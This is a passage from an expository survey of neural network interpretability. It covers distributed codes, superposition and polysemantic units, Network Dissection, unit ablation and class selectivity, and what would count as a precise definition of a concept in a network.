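The local code wastes capacity because each unit is almost always off. A unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. That is one bit if the unit is on half the time, but only 0.011 bits if it is on for one class in 1,000. The waste is worst for things with independent properties. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, asks whether a network should have a unit for "big, yellow, Volkswagen". Separate units for size, colour and make can represent that car and every other combination of those properties.

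A group of units can locate something more precisely when each unit responds to a wider range of positions. If each unit responds to a dot anywhere within a circular zone of a plane, and the zones are large and overlapping, a dot activates many units, and only a small area lies within exactly that set of zones. As the dot moves along a line, the set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and it crosses more edges when the zones are larger. Hinton and colleagues find that accuracy in a k-dimensional space is proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

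Distributed codes also help a network to generalise. If it represents chimpanzees and gorillas with similar patterns of activity, the weight changes that teach it that chimpanzees like onions automatically raise its estimate that gorillas do too. With one unit per animal, the network would need an additional process to generalise in this way.

Representing each thing as a pattern across many units can create ambiguity when several things are present at once. If the pattern for "tiger" is 0011 and the pattern for "zebra" is 0101, a picture of both might produce 0111, which could be the pattern for "lion". The count of 2ⁿ patterns for n units therefore applies only to representing one thing at a time. Hinton and colleagues restrict their argument for large zones to cases where the features present at any moment are sparse for this reason.

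None of this proves that training will find a code that uses few units. Barez and colleagues credit another paper by Hinton from 1986 with showing that networks can learn distributed representations, but that doesn't establish that they learn them because they need fewer units. The training error includes no reward for using fewer units, so the saving should matter mainly where units are scarce. Units often aren't scarce for the classes themselves. The last group of layers in ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels for 1,000 classes, so each class could have its own channel with more than half left over. Any shortage would be of units for the many features the network uses to work out the class.

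### More features than units

Shared parts do not easily explain why some units respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a unit in an image classifier that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer may represent more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions, so that most units help represent several unrelated features.

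Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy model, a very small network with invented data. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m units, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature in the small layer. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction. The vector b is a list of adjustable constants, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)² over features and examples, where I_i is the importance assigned to feature i.

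With three features and two units, the directions can point 120 degrees apart, as (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a feature with value 1 adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 0.5 from each of the others. If b is zero, the readings are:

| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
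| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The ReLU removes the interference completely when one feature is active. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the layer gives the same output as for an empty input, so no method could recover the features from that output, as Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

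Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise zero. The alternative is to give two features a unit each and always guess p for the third, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when exactly two features are active, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), and 3 when all three are, which has probability p³. Its average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The two arrangements have equal error at p = 1/3. At p = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, about 65 times as large. As features become rarer, the error from dropping one falls roughly in proportion to p, while the error from overlap falls roughly in proportion to p².

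The non-linear step is essential. For a version of the model without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues show that training in effect minimises

Σ I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j(W_j·W_i)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term rewards the network for representing a feature, and the second penalises any overlap between directions. In this balance, it never pays to represent more features than there are units. With the ReLU and one active feature, negative overlaps such as the −0.5 above cost nothing.

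Trained models behaved this way. One toy model had two units to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were nearly always active, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found broadly similar results in a different toy model, where features of similar importance were more likely to share dimensions. The training method matters as well as the data. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, changed the degree of superposition.

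Superposition also limits what a linear probe can find. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one unit, one as a positive output and the other as a negative output. When each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, a ReLU recovers about 99 per cent of the variation in each. The best linear probe recovers only 50 per cent, however rare the features are. A poor probe result therefore does not show that a feature is missing.

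In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove how many features can be active at once before the readings fail. They simplify the problem by treating each feature as either on or off and checking only whether the readings after the ReLU identify the right set. For n features in d units, suitable directions can handle about d/log n active features with high probability if the features are drawn at random. The number falls to about √d if the directions must work for every possible set of active features. Leaving out constant factors, a layer of 2,048 units with 20,000 features could handle about 207 random active features, or 45 in the worst case.

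Interference between features adds up faster in the worst case than it does for random features. When a layer has many more features than its d units, well-spread feature directions overlap by about 1/√d, positively or negatively. In the worst case, k active features all shift a reading in the same direction, for a total of k/√d, which becomes as large as the signal when k reaches √d. For random features, most of the shifts cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of k.

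These theorems show that a layer can store many more features than it has units if few are active at once, but they don't show that training a large classifier produces such a layer. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings apply to real networks. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, add that the 2022 experiments covered only the case of unlimited data, where a network can't memorise its examples. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports experiments on language models in which early layers tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers included dedicated units for high-level features.

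### Sharing by accident

Polysemantic units, which represent more than one feature, can appear even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that random starting weights are enough to produce them. At the start of training, each feature happens to be slightly more correlated with one unit than with the others, and gradient descent amplifies that correlation. If training also favours having few active units, that unit ends up as the only one to represent that feature. A unit that starts out as the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes may therefore end up representing both.

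*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report by the same group, calculates how often this should happen. With n features and m units, two given features have the same best unit with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 features and 10,000 units, that makes about 50 collisions, even though there are ten units for every feature. Collisions only become rare when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features, which is a million in this example.

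The group tested this in a model like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with enough units for every feature and a penalty on the layer's total activity. The penalty pushes all non-zero weights towards zero with equal strength, while training to represent a feature strengthens each weight in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish. If two features share a unit with the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them stops being represented there. If they have opposite signs, the output ReLU can distinguish them without adding to the loss, so training does not push them into different units. Because the signs are random, about half of the pairs that initially share a unit should continue to do so, and the number of polysemantic units in the experiments followed the predicted trend.

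The experiment presents only one feature at a time. A commenter on the report objected that this lets features share a unit without interfering with each other, and predicted that polysemantic units would become much rarer or disappear if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. They also acknowledged that training rarely uses their penalty on activity, although other parts of a network, such as its non-linear steps, might have a similar effect. So they have shown that polysemantic units can arise by accident, but not how many of those in large networks did.

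### Telling necessity from accident

Some apparently polysemantic units need neither explanation. In the two-unit layer with the four animals, both units respond to stripes and to being a cat, but the two features' directions, A + B and A − B, are at right angles. The layer has two units for two features, so the features are rotated relative to the units, not in superposition. In language models, the cause may be the words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that measures of polysemanticity can mistake one word with several senses for several concepts. A unit that is active for both neckwear and drawn matches might be responding to the word "tie".

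When two unrelated features share a unit, examining that unit alone won't reveal why, because two features with opposite signs in one unit are a typical outcome of both toy models. Telling the causes apart requires looking at the rest of the layer. Superposition caused by a shortage of units requires more readable features than units, whereas accidental sharing can occur even when other units are unused. Shi and colleagues therefore treat finding more recoverable features than units as the evidence that would establish superposition caused by a shortage.

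Researchers could also widen the layer and retrain. Sharing caused by a shortage of units should disappear once there are about as many units as features, while accidental sharing should persist until the number of units is close to the square of the number of features. Retraining at the same width from new random weights is a weaker test. It should change which features share units by accident, but it may also change the groupings of features in superposition, because equally important features are interchangeable.

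*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a way to undo accidental sharing without retraining from scratch. The method is to duplicate the shared unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train briefly. The copies might then specialise, one in dogs and the other in aeroplanes. Success would not prove that the sharing had been accidental, because an extra unit would also help if the network had too few units.

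Lecomte and colleagues regard the two accounts as compatible, and a large network may well contain both kinds of sharing. Researchers would need to count the network's features to measure how much of each it has, but Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of "feature" they were confident in.

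## Do single units stand for classes or concepts?

The simplest precise definition of a concept in a network would be a unit that responds only to that concept. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, link the search for such units to the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience, in which a single brain cell responds to one person or thing. A classifier's output layer is designed this way, with a separate score for each class. It is less obvious whether units in earlier layers do the same.

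### Matching units to labelled concepts

Many units do respond to recognisable things. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how many with a picture collection called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts. These include colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The method has five steps:

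1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its picture and mark the region where the unit is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the marked region and the labelled region, and divide by the number that are in at least one of them. This score is called intersection over union, or IoU.
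5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

The 0.04 cut-off is low. If a concept covers 1 per cent of the pixels and the unit's marked regions cover 0.5 per cent, the unit passes when about 12 per cent of its marked area falls on the concept. That is much more than the 1 per cent expected by chance, but the other 88 per cent of the unit's strongest activity falls elsewhere.

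Bau and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge the labels. They used a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scenes, and showed raters the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer, raters confirmed a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of the human-written ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, classifies 114 of the 194 as object units, although the training labels named only scenes.

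When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more concepts had a matching unit. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new ones. They suggest that AlexNet may be limited in how well it can separate concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts help with the task.

### What happens when the units are mixed

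Bau and colleagues tested whether, with 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost any direction in the layer would match one. Earlier research had found random combinations of units to be as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which made each new "unit" a weighted sum of all the old ones but preserved the distances and angles between activation vectors. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

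A rotation can also increase the number of matches. In the two-unit layer with the tiger, zebra, lion and horse, turning the axes by 45 degrees would produce one unit for stripes and one for cats. The result for AlexNet is therefore evidence that training had aligned many concepts with individual units. One plausible reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately.

The rotation could not affect accuracy, because the next layer's weights can undo it. The test shows that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how many of their units match a concept. Training can also produce such a difference. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs during training, sharply reduced the number of matches, but accuracy was 50.5 per cent, close to the ordinary network's 50.0 per cent.

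The test does not show that a matched unit responds only to its concept, since a unit can pass the threshold for several concepts and the method keeps only the best match. It also can't show that the network uses the unit to classify pictures, because Bau and colleagues only measured the activations.

### Removing one unit at a time

Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit by switching the unit off and measuring the effect on the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most strongly to one class are also the most important. They measured a unit's class selectivity with the index

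SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average output for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. If a unit averages 0.9 for tigers and 0.1 for everything else, its index is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

A unit can have a high index and still carry little information about the class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for one class and off for the other nine has an index of 1 and conveys 0.47 bits about the class. A unit that is on for five classes and off for the other five has an index of only 0.38 but conveys 1 bit. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity and information also diverged in trained networks, where batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of units and raised the information they carried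 about the class.

Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much its removal hurt performance. The correlation between the two was only 0.095 in a small network for MNIST digits. In networks for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less harm. They concluded that good performance may not require selective units.

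Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on individual classes as well as overall. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

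These losses barely lower the overall figure, mainly because it is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Small gains in a few unrelated classes also offset some of the losses.

With 365 classes, the worst-hit class may show a large drop in accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the layer, and the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed units. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. Similarly, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off class-specific units in an audio model harmed recognition of those classes, while switching off random units did not.

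So a unit can matter a great deal to a class without standing for that class. The bed unit served at least two classes, and the bedroom class kept most of its accuracy without it. A unit's selectivity also only partly predicts which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from each unit's selectivity for every class, and it was right for 38 per cent of units in networks it was not trained on, which is far above chance.

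### Copies, and comparisons across layers

Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. If two units always give the same output, a network may lose either one with little effect, even if losing both would stop it from working. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed units cumulatively, in order of how selective or informative they were. In the fourth hidden layer of a network for CIFAR-10, they had to remove about 250 informative units to stop the network from classifying, although 100 of those units were enough for full performance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that different units store some of the same features. It describes some units as important for most classes, some for only a few and some for none.

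When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units in a network together, they obtained the same result as Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing selective or informative units usually did more harm than removing others, at least in networks with ReLUs and without batch normalisation. They explain the reversal as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

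Suppose, for example, that an early layer has two units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 7 points, respectively. A late layer has two units with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.9, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Removing the more selective unit in either layer does more damage, even though selectivity and damage are negatively correlated across all four units. This is because the late layer has redundant units and the early layer does not.

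A group of units can also be informative about the class when no single unit is. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units and two classes, where the class is A if exactly one unit is on and B otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither unit alone gives any information about the class, but the two together determine it. Each unit's selectivity is also zero, although the network needs both units to tell the classes apart.

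### Training networks without selective units

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out another limitation of ablation, which is that it removes a unit from a network that learned its other weights with that unit present. The damage shows how much the trained network relies on the unit, but a network that never learned such a unit might have worked just as well.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what the network was trained to minimise:

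loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

The average runs over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer. If α is negative, training penalises selectivity, and if it is positive, training rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting. Reducing selectivity had these effects:

| Network | Images | Reduction in average selectivity | Test accuracy |
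|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 variant | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy significantly, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25 per cent.

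A network could avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as in the rotation test. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares the layers of two networks and ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from one another, which would not be expected if the penalty had only rotated the selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity, and the highest value they could find generally decreased as the penalty grew stronger.

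The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where highly selective combinations remained at every penalty strength. This makes sense because the linear output layer needs directions in these layers that separate the classes, but those directions don't have to align with single units.

This is strong evidence against the idea that image classifiers need units for classes, although it comes from fairly small networks and images. It is weaker evidence about units for concepts. A unit for stripes that responded to half of all classes would have a low index and could largely avoid the penalty. A unit for beds that averaged 0.9 for five kinds of room out of 365 and 0.1 for the other places would have an index of 0.78, which is too close to the index of a unit for a single class to distinguish the two.

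Selectivity for simple visual features may matter more than selectivity for classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Ukita in which removing units that responded to edges at particular angles lowered accuracy more than removing less selective units did.

Selectivity also has some benefits that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, found that networks with less selective units classified naturally degraded images more accurately, by up to 4 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet. However, these networks were easier to fool with adversarial attacks, small changes to an image computed to cause a mistake.

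### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without selective units, why does ordinary training produce them? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues argue in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) that these units help early in training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Over the next few passes, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

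Ranadive and colleagues then penalised class selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. A strong penalty from the beginning clearly lowered the final accuracy, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass through the training data or later. They suggest that the network behaves almost like a linear one at first, so later layers can make crude use of class-selective units in earlier ones. On this account, the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from the start of training.

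The timing is good evidence that the first pass is special, but the explanation is less certain. A mild penalty from the beginning made little difference, and a strong one might disrupt early learning in ways unrelated to class-selective units. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did more harm early in training than later, but always less than removing random ones. In the last group of layers, removing selective units was more damaging throughout training. Rewarding selectivity in the first few passes did not help.

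### How common are single-concept units?

Larger models have more units that respond to one thing, but these make up a smaller share of all units. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same text or images through independently trained models. They paired units from two models if each unit's responses were the closest match to the other's, and called the paired units "Rosetta Neurons". The largest language model had 30 billion weights, and the largest vision model had 5 billion.

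The number of paired units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units would therefore have three to five times as many paired units, and their share of the total would fall to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained networks had few pairs and showed no such trend. The paired units also became more selective in larger models, while the others stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which the most useful features get their own units and the rest remain in superposition.

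These units can be useful. Dravid and colleagues used their activations to pick out text from one domain of computer code, and further training on that text worked as well as training on text with the correct domain labels. But if the trend continues, a description based only on these units would leave out a growing share of a large model.

Single-concept units were even rarer in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. Knauer and colleagues studied it using records from a hospital emergency department, looking for units whose outputs were strongly associated with one diagnosis and much less with others. Fewer than 1 per cent of units passed their statistical tests for both properties. This figure depends on the list of diagnoses, since a unit might respond to something that is not on it.

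### Testing the labels

A claim that a unit stands for "dog" also depends on how researchers score the label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat. Three ways of scoring four possible labels give these results:

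| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the IoU singles out "pet" as the unit's label. Checking only the pictures that activate the unit can't rule out "animal", which is too broad, and checking only the pictures that fit a label can't rule out "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

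Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of scoring methods. One randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds as many false labels as there are correct ones, which makes the concept too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scoring methods on units in vision and language models, and only five passed both tests, including IoU and ordinary correlation.

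The IoU step of Network Dissection can detect labels that are too broad, but its human raters could not, because Bau and colleagues showed them only the patches that activated a unit most. The 71 per cent acceptance rate therefore shows that the labels fit a unit's strongest responses, but not that the unit responds whenever the concept is present. Labels for polysemantic units are often too narrow instead, such as "cat" for a unit that responds to both cats and cars.

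Even a sound score is only an estimate from a limited set of pictures. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice of a label as machine learning in reverse, in which a researcher looks for a concept that fits a given unit. This lets them borrow the mathematics that predicts how well a trained model will do on new data. If the score is simply the share of n pictures on which the unit and the label agree, and there are K candidate labels, then with probability 1 − δ every estimate is within

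√(log(2K/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. With 1,197 labels, 10,000 pictures and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 0.023. For IoU, n counts only the pictures in which the unit is active or the concept is present. In one of their simulated cases, the concept appears in one picture in 1,000 and the unit is active in one in 20. Only about 500 of the 10,000 pictures then count, and the margin grows to about 0.10, although the true IoU is 0.018. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error will often be smaller, but labels for rare concepts clearly need far more data.

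The best-scoring label can also change from one set of pictures to another. Yan and colleagues measure this by repeatedly resampling the available pictures and choosing a label each time. They then give each unit a set of possible concepts, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one.

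## What would count as a precise definition of a concept?

Researchers can score how well the label "dog" fits a unit, but the score depends on an agreed definition of a dog and on "dog" being in the list of candidate labels. Rudin and colleagues point out that interpreting every unit in a network would require a comprehensive set of human concepts, which is hard to find, create or even parameterize. Researchers would also need to know how the concepts build on one another, because a network can't represent something as complex as the weather before it has represented colours and textures. There could be thousands of concepts, too many to arrange by hand. Some fields have no list at all. Materials scientists, for example, have generally not defined the geometric patterns that determine how a material behaves.

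Existing methods define each concept separately, either by a set of representative samples or as a yes-or-no variable. Rudin and colleagues point out that neither suits a continuous property such as a patient's age or the size of a tumour, because someone has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 20 millimetres for "large" would group a 21-millimetre tumour with a 60-millimetre one rather than with a 19-millimetre one.

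### Five tests for a definition

A precise and useful definition of a concept in a network should pass five tests:

- It settles every case. For any input, it determines whether the concept is present, or how strongly.
- It survives a change of examples. Two researchers who collect different pictures of striped things arrive at the same concept.
- It survives retraining. If someone trains the network again from new random weights, the definition can determine whether the new network has the same concept.
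- It connects to what the network does. Changing whatever the definition picks out changes the output as the concept would lead us to expect.
- People can state the concept in human terms.

A definition can pass one test and fail another. The rule "A + B is above 3" decides every case in the two-unit layer with the tiger, zebra, lion and horse, but it doesn't show that "striped" is the right word for the result. Researchers disagree about whether the last test is fair, since a network may use concepts that people have no words for.

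### What a set of examples leaves open

Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its intension, or meaning. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, illustrates the difference. Someone could define "metro" by pointing to every metro system on earth, and "tree" by listing properties such as growing roots and being made of wood. A set of sample pictures is only part of an extension. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that such a set is too little to determine a meaning.

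Räz discusses a scene classifier in which Network Dissection matched units to "airplane". The network had apparently learned to detect planes because they help identify airfields and hangars. But Räz argues that saying the network learned the concept "airplane" requires human interpretation, because the same region of a picture fits several descriptions. In a region where people see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that evidence of this kind doesn't settle what a word refers to.

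More photographs of planes will not help distinguish "plane" from "shiny tube" if every plane in them is also a shiny tube. Researchers would need pictures that only one of these descriptions fits, such as a plane with matt paint or a steel pipe with rungs. Even then, other descriptions might fit all the pictures equally well.

A fixed list of labels is also a problem because the best explanation on the list may still be false if the true one is missing. Räz takes this point from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Concept vectors avoid the problem because users can supply examples of any concept, but the examples remain ambiguous.

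*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition that ties examples to descriptions. Given a set of objects and a set of sentences that are each true or false of each object, a concept is a group of the objects paired with a group of the sentences. The first group must contain every object for which all the sentences in the second are true, and the second must contain every sentence that is true of all the objects in the first.

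Suppose the objects are the four animals and the sentences are "it is striped", "it is a cat" and "it has hooves". The tiger and the zebra are the only striped animals, and "it is striped" is the only sentence true of both, so "striped" is a concept. If we remove the zebra, the tiger is the only striped animal left, and "it is a cat" is also true of it, so the only concept that still includes stripes is "striped cat". The definition always gives a definite answer, but a concept exists only relative to the chosen objects and sentences, and it can disappear when the examples change.

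Räz suggests looking for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses. For example, researchers can compare a concept vector with an artificial image generated to activate the network as strongly as possible. Agreement between the two would make "airplane" more credible but wouldn't rule out the shiny tube, since a person still has to choose or interpret pictures in both methods.

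### Vectors, prototypes and clouds

A concept vector with a threshold classifies every activation pattern in its layer as having the concept or not, and researchers can measure the vector's influence on a class score. However, changing the examples can change the vector, as when the tiger and the horse alone produced the direction 3A − B instead of A + B. Retraining is a bigger problem, because the vector is a list of weights for particular units, and the units of a new network need not correspond to the old ones. A researcher can repeat the procedure on the new network and obtain another vector, but the procedure doesn't determine whether the two vectors stand for the same concept.

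The traditional way to define a concept is to list conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A concept can also be defined by prototypes, which are typical cases to which other things are compared. Rudin and colleagues describe image classifiers that use prototypes and so need no list of conditions that every member of a class must meet. One compares the activation vector of a handwritten digit with 15 learned prototypes. Another, ProtoPNet, compares patches of a bird photograph with typical parts of 200 kinds of birds, such as the head and wing bars of a clay-coloured sparrow.

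Prototypes still depend on the examples. Suppose that in the two-unit layer the tiger is the prototype for "striped" and the horse is the prototype for "plain", and we assign each animal to the nearer prototype. The points nearer to the tiger are exactly those where 3A − B is above 3, so this is the same faulty rule as before, with the same two mistakes. Adding the zebra and the lion as prototypes would correct both mistakes, but only because we would be supplying the right answers for those two animals.

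Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, represent a concept by a set of vectors, one for each photograph that shows it. For the concept "car", they start with photographs in which the pixels showing a car are marked. For each photograph, they look for one weight per channel such that the weighted sum of the layer's feature maps matches the marked region as closely as possible. These weights form a vector, which they call a local concept embedding. They then describe the set of vectors as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

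Mikriukov and colleagues applied the method to six vision networks and three image collections, and found that the clouds often had more structure than a single vector can express. A concept could split into sub-concepts, such as nearby and distant cars, and different concepts could overlap. In one layer of DETR, a network that finds objects in pictures, the clouds for cars, buses and trucks partly merged. A single vector hides this structure because, even when trained on 50 to 100 pictures, it averages out the smaller sub-concepts.

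A cloud of vectors can represent borderline cases better than a single vector with a threshold, since a truck-like car can fall where two clouds overlap. But the cloud doesn't settle how many concepts there are. If nearby and distant cars form separate clusters, the network may have one concept with two forms, or two concepts for which English has one word. The clouds also depend on which photographs are used. Each vector separates a car from its surroundings in one photograph, so it can contain information about roads as well as cars. Mikriukov and colleagues count this as an advantage because it helps reveal whether a network relies on backgrounds, but it makes the cloud less suitable as a definition of "car".

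### Defining a concept by its role

Freiesleben asks what concepts do rather than what they are. People who have a concept can decide which things it applies to, and they can use it to perform tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Both abilities come in degrees, since the same child may fail when a number is negative.

From these two roles, Freiesleben derives two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the variable m represents mass because raising it raises the predicted pull.

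Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts but don't represent them in single units. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues displayed had an IoU of at most 30 per cent with their concepts, and in a ResNet as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would only slightly reduce how well the network recognises planes. That is a guess, and it may be too low, given how much accuracy classes lost when Zhou and colleagues removed each class's ten most important units. However, even a large loss would be consistent with Freiesleben's conclusion, because it would show only that a group of units has the role.

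A role isn't tied to particular units, so a retrained network could have the same concept in a different place. But the definition leaves some cases unsettled, because Freiesleben sets no minimum for how reliably a part must respond or how large an effect removing it must have. He also doubts that anyone can give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a concept, and relies instead on what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblances, overlapping similarities among things that may have no single feature in common.

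Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be identified in different contexts. "Financial institution" is such a unit because it stays the same from one sentence to the next, unlike the word "bank," which can also mean the side of a river. Barez and colleagues explicitly drop the requirement that people can describe the concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which people don't use as a concept but a classifier might use to tell sweaters from shoes.

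This definition covers more of what a network may contain, but it doesn't explain how to tell that two activations carry the same unit of information, which a definition was supposed to do. To apply the definition, Barez and colleagues look for a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the concept and causally affects its expression, but they warn that this structure may not be the only one. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

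### Interactions between parts of the input

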